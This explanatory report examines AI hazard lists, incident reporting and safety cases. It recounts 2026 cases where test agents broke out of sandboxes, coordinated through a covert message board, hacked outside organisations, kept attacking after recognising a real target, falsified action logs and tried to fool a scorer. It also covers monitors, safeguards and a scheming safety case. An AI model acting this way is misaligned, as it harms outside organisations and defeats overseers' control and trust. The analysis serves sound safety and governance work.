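Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everybody worked alone, without instruction, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

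The tasks were individual steps from a method for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. The main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the AI model cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

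The trial had so little power because the work was much harder than anyone expected. When the researchers planned it, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With the rates they actually saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group to detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 90% power and a one-sided 5% test:

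n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, this is about 350 people per group, four or five times as many as took part.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often than the others (68.8% against 55.3%) and finished about six days sooner on average. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, though it still gives the best available estimate of an average effect.

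The participants' records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, confidence in the models fell among participants who used them and rose among those who didn't.

### What the trial shows about the hazard

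The trial was also a rare test of expert judgement. Specialists and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of beginners would succeed without AI and 27% with it, or about 9 and 21 people. Only nine succeeded across both groups, so the forecast for the AI group was far too high. But the forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval, so the experts may or may not have been wrong about how much AI helps.

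Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They made success easier than it would be in reality by providing an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and by splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, and might be better at getting answers out of a model than somebody with four hours of training. The trial also does not show how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

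Most participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and similar systems, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The paper came out in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began, and companies have released several generations of models since. A trial large enough to give a narrow interval would take even longer to recruit for and run, so its result would probably describe models that nobody was using any more.

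None of this is a reason to take the hazard off the list. The German nuclear analysts kept the large pipe break on theirs even after sharply cutting its estimated frequency. Similarly, a precise finding of no benefit would have justified lighter safeguards for the 2025 models, but the next model would still need to be checked for "model helps somebody make a biological weapon". The trial even supports the entry in one respect, because five beginners completed all three core tasks with only the internet. Hands-on skill is therefore a weaker barrier than some people had assumed, at least in a well-stocked laboratory.

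Developers were already making decisions without such data. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution for biological risks that year. According to Help Net Security, it did so again in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Further evaluations settled the question about Astra within weeks.

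Under this rule, the safeguards apply until somebody shows they are unnecessary. A null result with an upper limit of 2.62 can't show that, so the trial is consistent with the precautions. The rule does make safeguards hard to relax in biology, where a decisive test takes hundreds of people and many months. Cyber capabilities are much easier to test, because a model can attack a copy of a real system in an afternoon.

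### Should a list include what has never happened?

People who defend these lists argue that a company can't wait for incidents when the first one might kill a million people. The EU's drafters invoke the precautionary principle when scientific data don't yet allow a full assessment of the risk. Nuclear power offers a successful precedent, since analysts found the valve weakness known as event V before it caused a core to melt.

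The arithmetic of rare events supports listing risks that have no precedent. People have used frontier chatbots widely for about four years without a known catastrophe. By the same rule of thumb as for uneventful miles, four clean years rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year. If the true rate were one catastrophe every 50 years, the chance of seeing none in four years would be exp(−4/50), or 92%. Someone who initially considered that rate and no risk at all equally likely should now assign them probabilities of about 48% and 52%. This calculation treats all four years as equally informative, even though the models of 2022 could do much less than those of 2026. If only the past year counts, the record rules out only rates above about three catastrophes a year.

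But the same arithmetic applies to any other entry. A clean record is no stronger evidence against a fanciful catastrophe than against a realistic one, so a company can't use this argument to choose which hazards to include. It needs another test, such as a threat model with plausible steps or a measured capability. OpenAI's five criteria are meant as such a test, though a company that applies them strictly will drop hazards merely because it doesn't know how to measure them.

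The opposing argument is that a list without feedback from events records what its writers worry about, and that nothing will correct them if they are wrong. The history of persuasion as a listed risk supports this. In the same year, one company removed it from its list, another added it and a regulator made it compulsory. An aviation engineer who doubts a checklist entry can read about the crash behind it, but no accident report could show which of these decisions was right. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, which makes it more likely that a list depends on who wrote it.

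Evidence can correct such a list. The laboratory trial corrected the experts' forecasts, and it could have contradicted them much more strongly if the AI group had been larger. There is also evidence on the cyber category. OpenAI listed it in 2023, when its models were poor at hacking, and less than three years later one of them met the definition of Critical. This confirms that the capability was worth watching for, though it doesn't show that the capability will lead to a catastrophe.

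All of this feedback concerns hazards already on the list. Hong and colleagues designed a trial about viruses because people were already worried about them. The same goes for capability evaluations, apart from the open-ended ones, and for forecasts, which need a question first. So researchers can gradually find out that a listed hazard is smaller than they feared, but if a hazard is missing from the list, they have no trial to run or score to check. Since a claim of completeness is about missing hazards, the critics are largely right about it, though they are wrong about the hazards already listed.

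More trials would not solve that problem, but developers can adopt some safeguards without first identifying the hazard. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal to limit how far AI systems may surpass human abilities until developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models do. A limit on general capability would give some protection against hazards that nobody has thought of, much as rested operators and working equipment do at an oil depot. But it would be crude, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do with a laboratory or a computer network.

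## The 2026 agent breaches: a test of the existing lists

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, which made OpenAI treat safeguards as more urgent. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three other organisations. The known damage was modest, but the breaches are a useful test of the hazard lists because researchers and regulators had already published them, and because the breaches were investigated in far more detail than most AI incidents.

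### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no internet access or contact with other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and found they could leave messages for each other in a service that supplied software to all the sandboxes. They also used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

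OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. A few agents refused to take part. Another hesitated because the attack looked unauthorised, but carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

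The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to know how the test was scored, because they had worked out within hours how to produce the flags. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's scorer did not check for this. The difference matters for prevention, since hiding the solutions would not have stopped agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

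### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation in six of those runs. The models didn't have to escape from anything, because the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the instructions told the model that the machines had no internet access.

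Four of the six runs involved the same fictional company, which shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and kept going after it wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

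This record includes the total number of runs, which is unusual for AI incidents. Six breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If a developer with the same fault ran 10,000 tests, the formula for uneventful miles gives a 65% chance of seeing no breach (exp(−0.43)). The true chance is probably higher, because four of the six breaches came from one scenario.

Reports about other frontier developers followed. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account that puts the total number of incidents in the tens of thousands. That account presumably defines an incident much more loosely than Anthropic does.

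### What the lists contained beforehand

Three lists published before July 2026 cover this area: the MIT AI Risk Repository, the EU's Code of Practice, and a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The table uses the repository's subdomains rather than its individual entries, since few people would read all 1,725.

| List | Broad category | This scenario | Test environment as a source of harm |
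|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | Yes: AI pursuing its own goals, multi-agent risks, cyberattacks | No | No, though it labels some risks as arising before deployment |
| Code of Practice | Yes: loss of control, cyber offence | No; companies write their own scenarios | Partly: developers must guard against sabotage or escape by their own models |
| OWASP's agent list | Yes: rogue agents, abuse of privileges, insecure communication between agents | No | No; it is about agents in use |

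All three lists had the right broad categories, but that is an easy test to pass. Kumar and colleagues assigned at least one OWASP category to all 451 records in their registry that fell within the OWASP list's scope.

The closest categories also described somewhat different problems. OWASP's entry on communication is mainly about protecting messages that agents are supposed to exchange, whereas OpenAI's agents weren't supposed to exchange any. The multi-agent examples in the MIT repository mostly involve systems that people deliberately put together.

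The stricter rule requires an entry to lead an engineer to a check that would reveal the problem. The Code comes closest to meeting it, because a company that took escape seriously would have attacked its own sandbox first. But that part of the Code is mainly meant to protect the developer's models, and an engineer could satisfy it without asking whether a test might hurt another company.

The gap is understandable, because the lists treat testing mainly as a safeguard. The Code requires companies to evaluate their models for cyber offence, and ExploitGym is that kind of evaluation. A safeguard against one listed hazard created another hazard, as may have happened when Cruise programmed its cars to pull over quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that a test range containing only fictional companies can look low-risk.

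The breach was also hard to classify. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and later as models resorting to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. An analyst who searched in July for precedents under "security" would have missed those filed under "AI pursuing its own goals".

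### Earlier warnings

OpenAI's September 2024 system card for its o1 model described a close public precedent. In a hacking test, the target had failed to start, so the task was impossible as set. The model found a misconfigured part of the test infrastructure and used it to get the flag anyway. Nobody outside was affected, and OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but it noted that the model had gathered more access than its task called for once the intended route failed.

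That makes the breach look like an unknown known, like the accidents at Toulouse and Buncefield. An analyst could have found the o1 case in a few minutes, but would also have had to believe that something similar could reach another company's servers.

OpenAI's internal warnings were much stronger. Its technical report gives these dates for 2026:

- **8 May:** An agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed. It tried to break through the software service to reach the internet, and failed.
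- **12 May:** Another agent left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet. Around this time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy activity by the agents crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found.
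- **7 July:** Hacking tests resumed. The next day agents built a new message board and found another way online.

The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff at the same company had seen it in May and June.

### Turning the breach into a checklist entry

An entry based on the Hugging Face breach might look like this.

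| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | In July 2026, agents in a hacking test got online and broke into another company's systems. |
| Contributing conditions | Some tasks had no valid solution. Agents could work on them for days. Supposedly isolated runs shared a service. The company's usual safeguards and monitors were off. Staff had seen earlier warnings but had not stopped the runs. |
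| Question | If an agent can't complete its task as intended, what else can it reach, and who would stop it before it affected anyone outside? |
| Applies to | Any model that uses tools during training, testing or internal work, including tests that a partner runs |
| Evidence | An independent attempt to get out of the environment; a check that each task can be solved, or that the agent can safely give up; logs showing that monitors were running; a drill in which staff stop a run within a set time |

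Some evidence indicates how important these conditions were. During the breach, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was not running its monitor for the models' written reasoning on the test. When it later applied the current version to the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

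The entry could easily be too narrow. The answer to "Has the company fixed the flaw in the software service?" would have been yes on 7 July, the day before the agents found another flaw. "Can a model break out of its sandbox?" would not have covered Anthropic's cases, in which the internet connection was already open. A question limited to hacking tests would also leave out at least one case. The News International's *Australia promises changes to criminal law with AI addition* describes an OpenAI agent that got into files on an Australian government health portal in June while researching public spending on medicine.

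The entry "Could the AI behave unexpectedly?" is at the other extreme. The answer is always yes, and a developer can reply that it has safeguards. The entry covers every incident in this section but doesn't identify what to check.

The table's entry would probably have exposed Anthropic's fault, because anyone trying to reach the internet from the test machines would have succeeded at once. Anthropic agrees that checking every connection beforehand would have helped. However, the entry's wording already takes Anthropic's cases into account, so this isn't a blind test.

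A later incident shows why the entry should require a drill as well as a monitor. The state of California alleges in a lawsuit that on 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the allegation that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. OpenAI had announced in August that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the allegation is correct, the August changes did not ensure a quick stop even at the company where the breach happened.

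### Whether other developers can learn from it

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that one company can learn from another's incident. Anthropic found its own three incidents within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic acted almost immediately on public news about a competitor, whereas in 1974 no airline outside United had received the warning about Dulles.

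But that news depended on voluntary decisions. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before anyone knew who was responsible, and OpenAI published a technical report and gave the outside investigators access. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, while it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested these claims, and not all of the 80 or more incidents were successful attacks.

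The outside investigation also left out some of what other developers most need to know. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. They could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

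OpenAI's account fills part of the gap. The company reports that probing of the infrastructure and forbidden communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced some of the probing. Outsiders cannot verify this. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

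### What the laws require companies to report

Reporting laws could make disclosure depend less on goodwill, but most require a report only after serious harm has occurred. The descriptions below of Article 73 and the state laws follow Sidhu and colleagues.

| Law | What a company must report | Does the Hugging Face breach count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems such as hiring software | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not, since the agents were not a high-risk system in the Act's sense |
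| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Yes, according to Herbosch |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as California | Probably not |

Under Article 73, a company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. The separate rules for general-purpose models require a report without undue delay, and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

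Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. If every agent had run on the research model, OpenAI might have been able to argue that it had no duty to report the breach.

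Three of California's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. They cover death or injury caused by stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A company has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

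Whether the fourth category applies here is debatable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents falsified part of the record of their actions, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But the falsifications were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. It would be hard to show that they materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

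One of the best-documented AI incidents to date fell below California's reporting threshold, but the state still sued OpenAI over it in November, for public nuisance and unfair competition.

### GovAI's proposals and the burden of reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, proposes lowering the reporting threshold to include near misses and incidents in training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would be independently investigated. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan fixes and share the lessons, and regulators would check that they had made the fixes. GovAI also wants better ways to trace an agent to its source, and trials of "safe harbour" arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly.

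Under these rules, the failed attempt of 8 May could have counted as a near miss, depending on the definition. OpenAI would probably have had to report the internet access that its staff noticed later that month, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The main objection to a low reporting threshold is the burden. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in their six-day investigation. At that price, investigating 80 incidents would cost $32 million in credits alone, and investigating tens of thousands would be unaffordable. Sidhu and colleagues say that companies' monitors already produce more alerts than people can easily check, so a low threshold might make the important reports harder to find. Small developers also have few people to write reports.

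Analysts in the nuclear precursor programme screen out most reports before studying the rest. AI regulators could do the same, starting with simple questions such as whether the agent reached a system outside the company, and whether it continued after someone pointed out a limit or it identified one in its own reasoning. Writing a short report on each near miss and fully investigating a few would cost much less than investigating everything, and GovAI reserves independent investigation for serious cases.

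Companies can also object that what they disclose may be used against them. In its complaint, California uses the number of incidents that OpenAI gave investigators as evidence against the company. McGregor thinks this kind of outcome discourages companies from keeping records. A safe harbour would reduce that risk, but a broad one could shield a company that had ignored repeated warnings. The aviation scheme handles this by excluding accidents and crimes, and AI regulators would have to make similar exclusions.

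GovAI's brief is about frontier developers, but some risks come from elsewhere. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models can power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They want independent incident reporting to cover open models and the agents people build with them. Open models may have no single developer who sees what happens, so reports would have to come from victims, hosting companies and researchers.

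Governments have begun to respond. In November, Australia's prime minister promised an AI regulator and mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Washington State's attorney general wants businesses to tell residents when an AI agent accesses their personal data without authorisation (Riley, 2026, *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*). But at the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

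A reporting duty also can't help until the company notices the incident. OpenAI says it learned only in August that its agent had entered the Australian health portal in June.

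## What a safety case can claim from a hazard list

Better incident reports would give AI developers more to learn from, but each developer would still have to decide what its own hazard list proves. "We used a hazard checklist" could mean that someone read through the list or that the list includes every serious hazard, and these two claims need very different evidence.

### Three claims and what would defeat them

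In safety-case research, a defeater is a fact that would undermine a claim. The table gives three claims that a developer might base on a hazard list, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence and defeaters for each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Consideration:** the team considered every entry on a named list | The list's edition; who took part; for each entry, the hazard it suggested in this system or the reason it doesn't apply | A skipped entry; a wrong reason for setting one aside; participants who didn't understand the system |
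| **Coverage:** the team's list covers every hazard type in a named record up to a given date | A frozen copy of the record; a strict rule for what counts as a match; the result for every event | One event before that date that matches nothing, or that matches only because an entry is vague |
| **No severe omission:** no hazard above a stated severity is missing | A definition of severity; a model of the system and its surroundings; searches by people who haven't seen the list; reasons why other routes to severe harm are closed | One credible unlisted route to harm above the threshold, even if it has never happened |

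An assessor can check consideration and coverage by comparing documents. No document lists every possible hazard, so the claim that no severe hazard is missing always depends partly on judgement.

To claim that a hazard list covers the incident record, a safety team would have to check the list against every record as well as the record's categories. Kumar and colleagues sort the events in the Agent Incident Registry into eight families by how they began, but one of these is "other", which holds 113 of the 487 records. A list could therefore match all eight families and still miss something in nearly a quarter of the record. Reading every record at ten minutes each would take one person about two working weeks, which is manageable for a company that builds agents.

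A developer can sometimes support a claim that its hazard list omits nothing severe by restricting the system rather than adding hazards to the list. If an agent can reach only a copy of some code, and nobody uses what it writes, it has few ways to cause a billion-dollar loss. The safety case then depends on those limits, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both wrong about the limits on their test agents in 2026.

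The severity threshold also has to be something an outsider can check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the six reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

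DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI would need some awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops less skilled people from doing it. The reviewers answered with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

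Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold, but the CrowdStrike accident is enough to refute the claim about oversight. If an honest mistake can pass ordinary checks and do that much damage, an AI might not need exceptional stealth to do the same.

### Which hazards belong in a frontier safety case

Feakins and colleagues write that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify in a frontier AI system. One of their examples is a system with a wrongly specified goal. Some researchers restrict their safety cases to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under that restriction, a wrong goal counts as a hazard only if the foreseeable damage is that large, and who decides.

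An engineer would normally list a wrong goal as a hazard first and estimate the damage afterwards. If a team applies the severity threshold before making that estimate, it may discard a hazard without knowing how bad the result could be.

The top-level goal of Feakins and colleagues' sample argument, which is meant only as an illustration, is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two hazardous events: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Even perfect control of both hazards would not establish the top-level goal without a further argument that nothing else could cause a catastrophe.

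The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found the same problem in its wider framework, which sorts severe risks into misuse, AI research and misalignment. Combinations of these risks can fall between the categories, such as when a malicious user works with a scheming model. The framework also omits two kinds of risk that DeepMind's researchers had described elsewhere, namely mistakes and harmful interactions among many AI systems.

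Developers' published methods, which Mylius found unstructured, do not fill these gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A company that adopted each competitor's best practice would have scored only 47% on risk identification.

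These scores measure published commitments. A company may do more in private, and some have revised their frameworks since. But an outside assessor can't give a company credit for a search it hasn't described.

### A coding agent checked against three lists

Suppose a company that sells payroll software wants an AI agent to write code. The agent can read and change the company's code repository, run tests, open web pages and download software packages. An engineer approves each change before it reaches customers.

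The general checklist that MOD issued in 2007 has 77 entries. On a generous reading, about 27 of them apply to the agent. Lasers and exhaust gases don't, but the entries about safeguards are useful. "Component substitution", which might make a vehicle engineer think of a cheaper bolt, leads the team to ask what happens when the AI supplier replaces the model that the company tested. "Inaction of active protective systems" leads them to ask whether anyone could switch off the agent's monitor.

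The checklist is much weaker on how the agent itself could go wrong. Its closest entry for a web page containing hidden instructions to the agent is "Security breaches".

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, and about ten are clearly relevant to this agent. The definition of security vulnerabilities mentions software development toolchains, which should prompt an engineer to consider malicious packages. "Overreliance and unsafe use" suggests a reviewer who approves changes without reading them. The team can set aside others, such as environmental harm, if it records that they are outside the scope of this safety case. The definitions include very little about how to stop the agent or repair the damage.

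The Agent Incident Registry gives the most specific questions. Its fields record which part of a system was involved, how the event began, how independently the agent acted, what followed and which safeguards existed. The payroll company's agent is both a coding agent and a browser agent. Six of the eight ways an event can begin are relevant to it (all except "physical environment" and "other"), so the team has twelve combinations to work through. For example, "coding agent" with "no-adversary autonomous action" leads the team directly to the case of the deleted database at Replit.

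However, the registry lacks some of the information the company most needs. Kumar and colleagues list the agent's tool access as unknown in all 487 records, and they found too few sources to analyse how much authority agents had or whether people could reverse the damage. The company therefore can't use the registry to determine which permissions to withhold.

The next table matches eight hazards of the payroll company's agent to the closest entry on each list.

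| Hazard | MOD checklist | MIT subdomain | Registry field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the agent to send out a stored password | Security breaches | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Indirect prompt injection |
| The agent installs a malicious package | Viruses | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Malicious component |
| The agent deletes data although nobody is attacking it | Inadvertent activation | Lack of capability or robustness | No-adversary autonomous action |
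| An engineer approves a harmful change without reading it | Deviation in supervision and checking | Overreliance and unsafe use | Human acted on output |
| The agent breaks into another company's system to finish a task | None | AI pursuing its own goals | No-adversary autonomous action |
| The company can't restore what the agent deleted | Damage repair | None | Remediation |
| One faulty change reaches every customer at once | Systems redundancy and diversity | Lack of capability or robustness | None |
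| The supplier replaces the model after testing | Component substitution | None | None |

The three lists provide 19 matches for eight hazards, so 11 of the matches are repeats. The first four hazards appear on all three lists under different names. The eight are examples rather than a random sample, so these figures don't measure how much the lists overlap in general. Several matches are loose. Few engineers who read "inadvertent activation" would think of an agent deleting a database on purpose because it misunderstood its task.

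The repetition is weak evidence of completeness because the AI lists aren't independent. The gaps are more informative. If the company had used only the two AI lists, it might not have asked about a replaced model, which an old military checklist covers in two words.

### What the three lists leave out

None of the lists specifically covers what the agent will do if its task is impossible, although that was an important condition in the attack on Hugging Face. Kumar and colleagues suggest looking for such hazards by varying the agent's workload, permissions, starting state and chances of recovery without adding an attacker. The payroll company could give the agent a test that can't pass, a half-finished database change or a password that grants too much access, and watch what it does.

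Mylius recommends STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that engineers use in aviation, rail and other industries. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and then asks how each control action could be unsafe. For the engineer's approval of a change, the analyst would ask four questions:

- What if the engineer never responds? The agent might treat silence as permission.
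- What if the engineer approves a harmful change?
- What if approval comes too early, before the tests finish?
- What if approval lasts too long? Permission for one change might also let through later changes that nobody has seen.

The last question identifies a hazard that none of the three lists describes. Mylius reports encouraging results from a trial at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on a service's reliability. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that is a judgement made in hindsight.

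STPA doesn't guarantee completeness either, because the analyst has to supply the losses and hazards at the start. Mylius's example is a research agent with access to a code repository and the web. The analysis starts from 18 hazards in an assumed threat model and follows one, the transmission of sensitive data to outsiders. If the threat model had omitted a loss, the later steps would probably not have revealed it.

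Some hazards depend on facts that only the company knows. For instance, its test database might contain real customers' bank details, or its test and live servers might share a password. A general list can't include these, so someone who knows the system has to help identify the hazards.

### The strongest claim the company could make

If the company finishes this work and resolves every gap it finds, its safety case could contain the following claim:

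> On 14 December 2026, two engineers completed hazard list 1.0 for version 1.0 of the coding agent, used as the attached system model describes. They considered every entry in MOD's general checklist (November 2007), all 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository (edition of 30 March 2026), and all twelve relevant combinations in the Agent Incident Registry (version frozen on 5 September 2026). They also read all 487 registry records. Every recorded event that could happen to this agent matches an entry on the list, and each of those entries leads to a named test. The appendix gives the reason for every exclusion. We do not claim that the list contains every hazard, or every severe one.

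The claim is that the company has considered each hazard on the list and that the list covers the system's hazards. The company could argue separately that it has limited the worst possible damage, for example by sending each change to 1% of customers first.

The edition dates matter because the sources keep changing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's page on its December 2025 update describes a repository built from 65 frameworks, nine fewer than in the edition Slattery and colleagues published in March 2026. The public version of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gives 4 September as the date of its last update, a day before Kumar and colleagues froze the version they analysed. Kumar and colleagues review the live registry every week, so an assessor who looked at it in December could see different records from the ones the engineers used.

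Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register, a company's record of identified risks, also record the scope, assumptions, methods and each change over time. The claim should therefore come with a list of events that require a review.

| Event | What the company has to redo |
|---|---|
| **New capability:** the supplier changes the model, or the agent passes a hacking test that it used to fail | Every exclusion based on something the agent couldn't do |
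| **New tool or permission:** the agent gets access to email or the live payroll database | The registry combinations for that tool, and the analysis of approvals |
| **Relevant incident:** the registry adds a case involving a coding or browser agent, or the company has a near miss | The match between the incident and the list; if nothing matches, a search for similar gaps |
| **New use:** the company applies the agent to a different product | The system model and the severity of each hazard |
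| **New edition** of a cited list, or six months without a review | The comparison with all three lists |

The December claim covers the record only up to 5 September 2026, so an incident in January 2027 could make it out of date but would not make it false. But if an assessor found an unmatched event from 2025 in the registry, the claim would have been false from the start.

New capabilities are the hardest trigger to apply, because they can appear between tests. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the corresponding danger level. The reviewers of its safety case point out that DeepMind is trying to improve some of the same abilities, such as situational awareness, because they make products more useful. They want DeepMind to state in the safety case what observed behaviour would make it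 invalid. The payroll company could name such a behaviour in advance, such as any attempt by the agent to use a password that nobody gave it.

### A useful minimum, or false confidence?

The case for checklists is that people repeatedly fail to use what their industry already knows. At Buncefield, for example, a checklist entry about overfilled tanks would have taken a minute to read, and nobody would have needed to foresee a new kind of accident.

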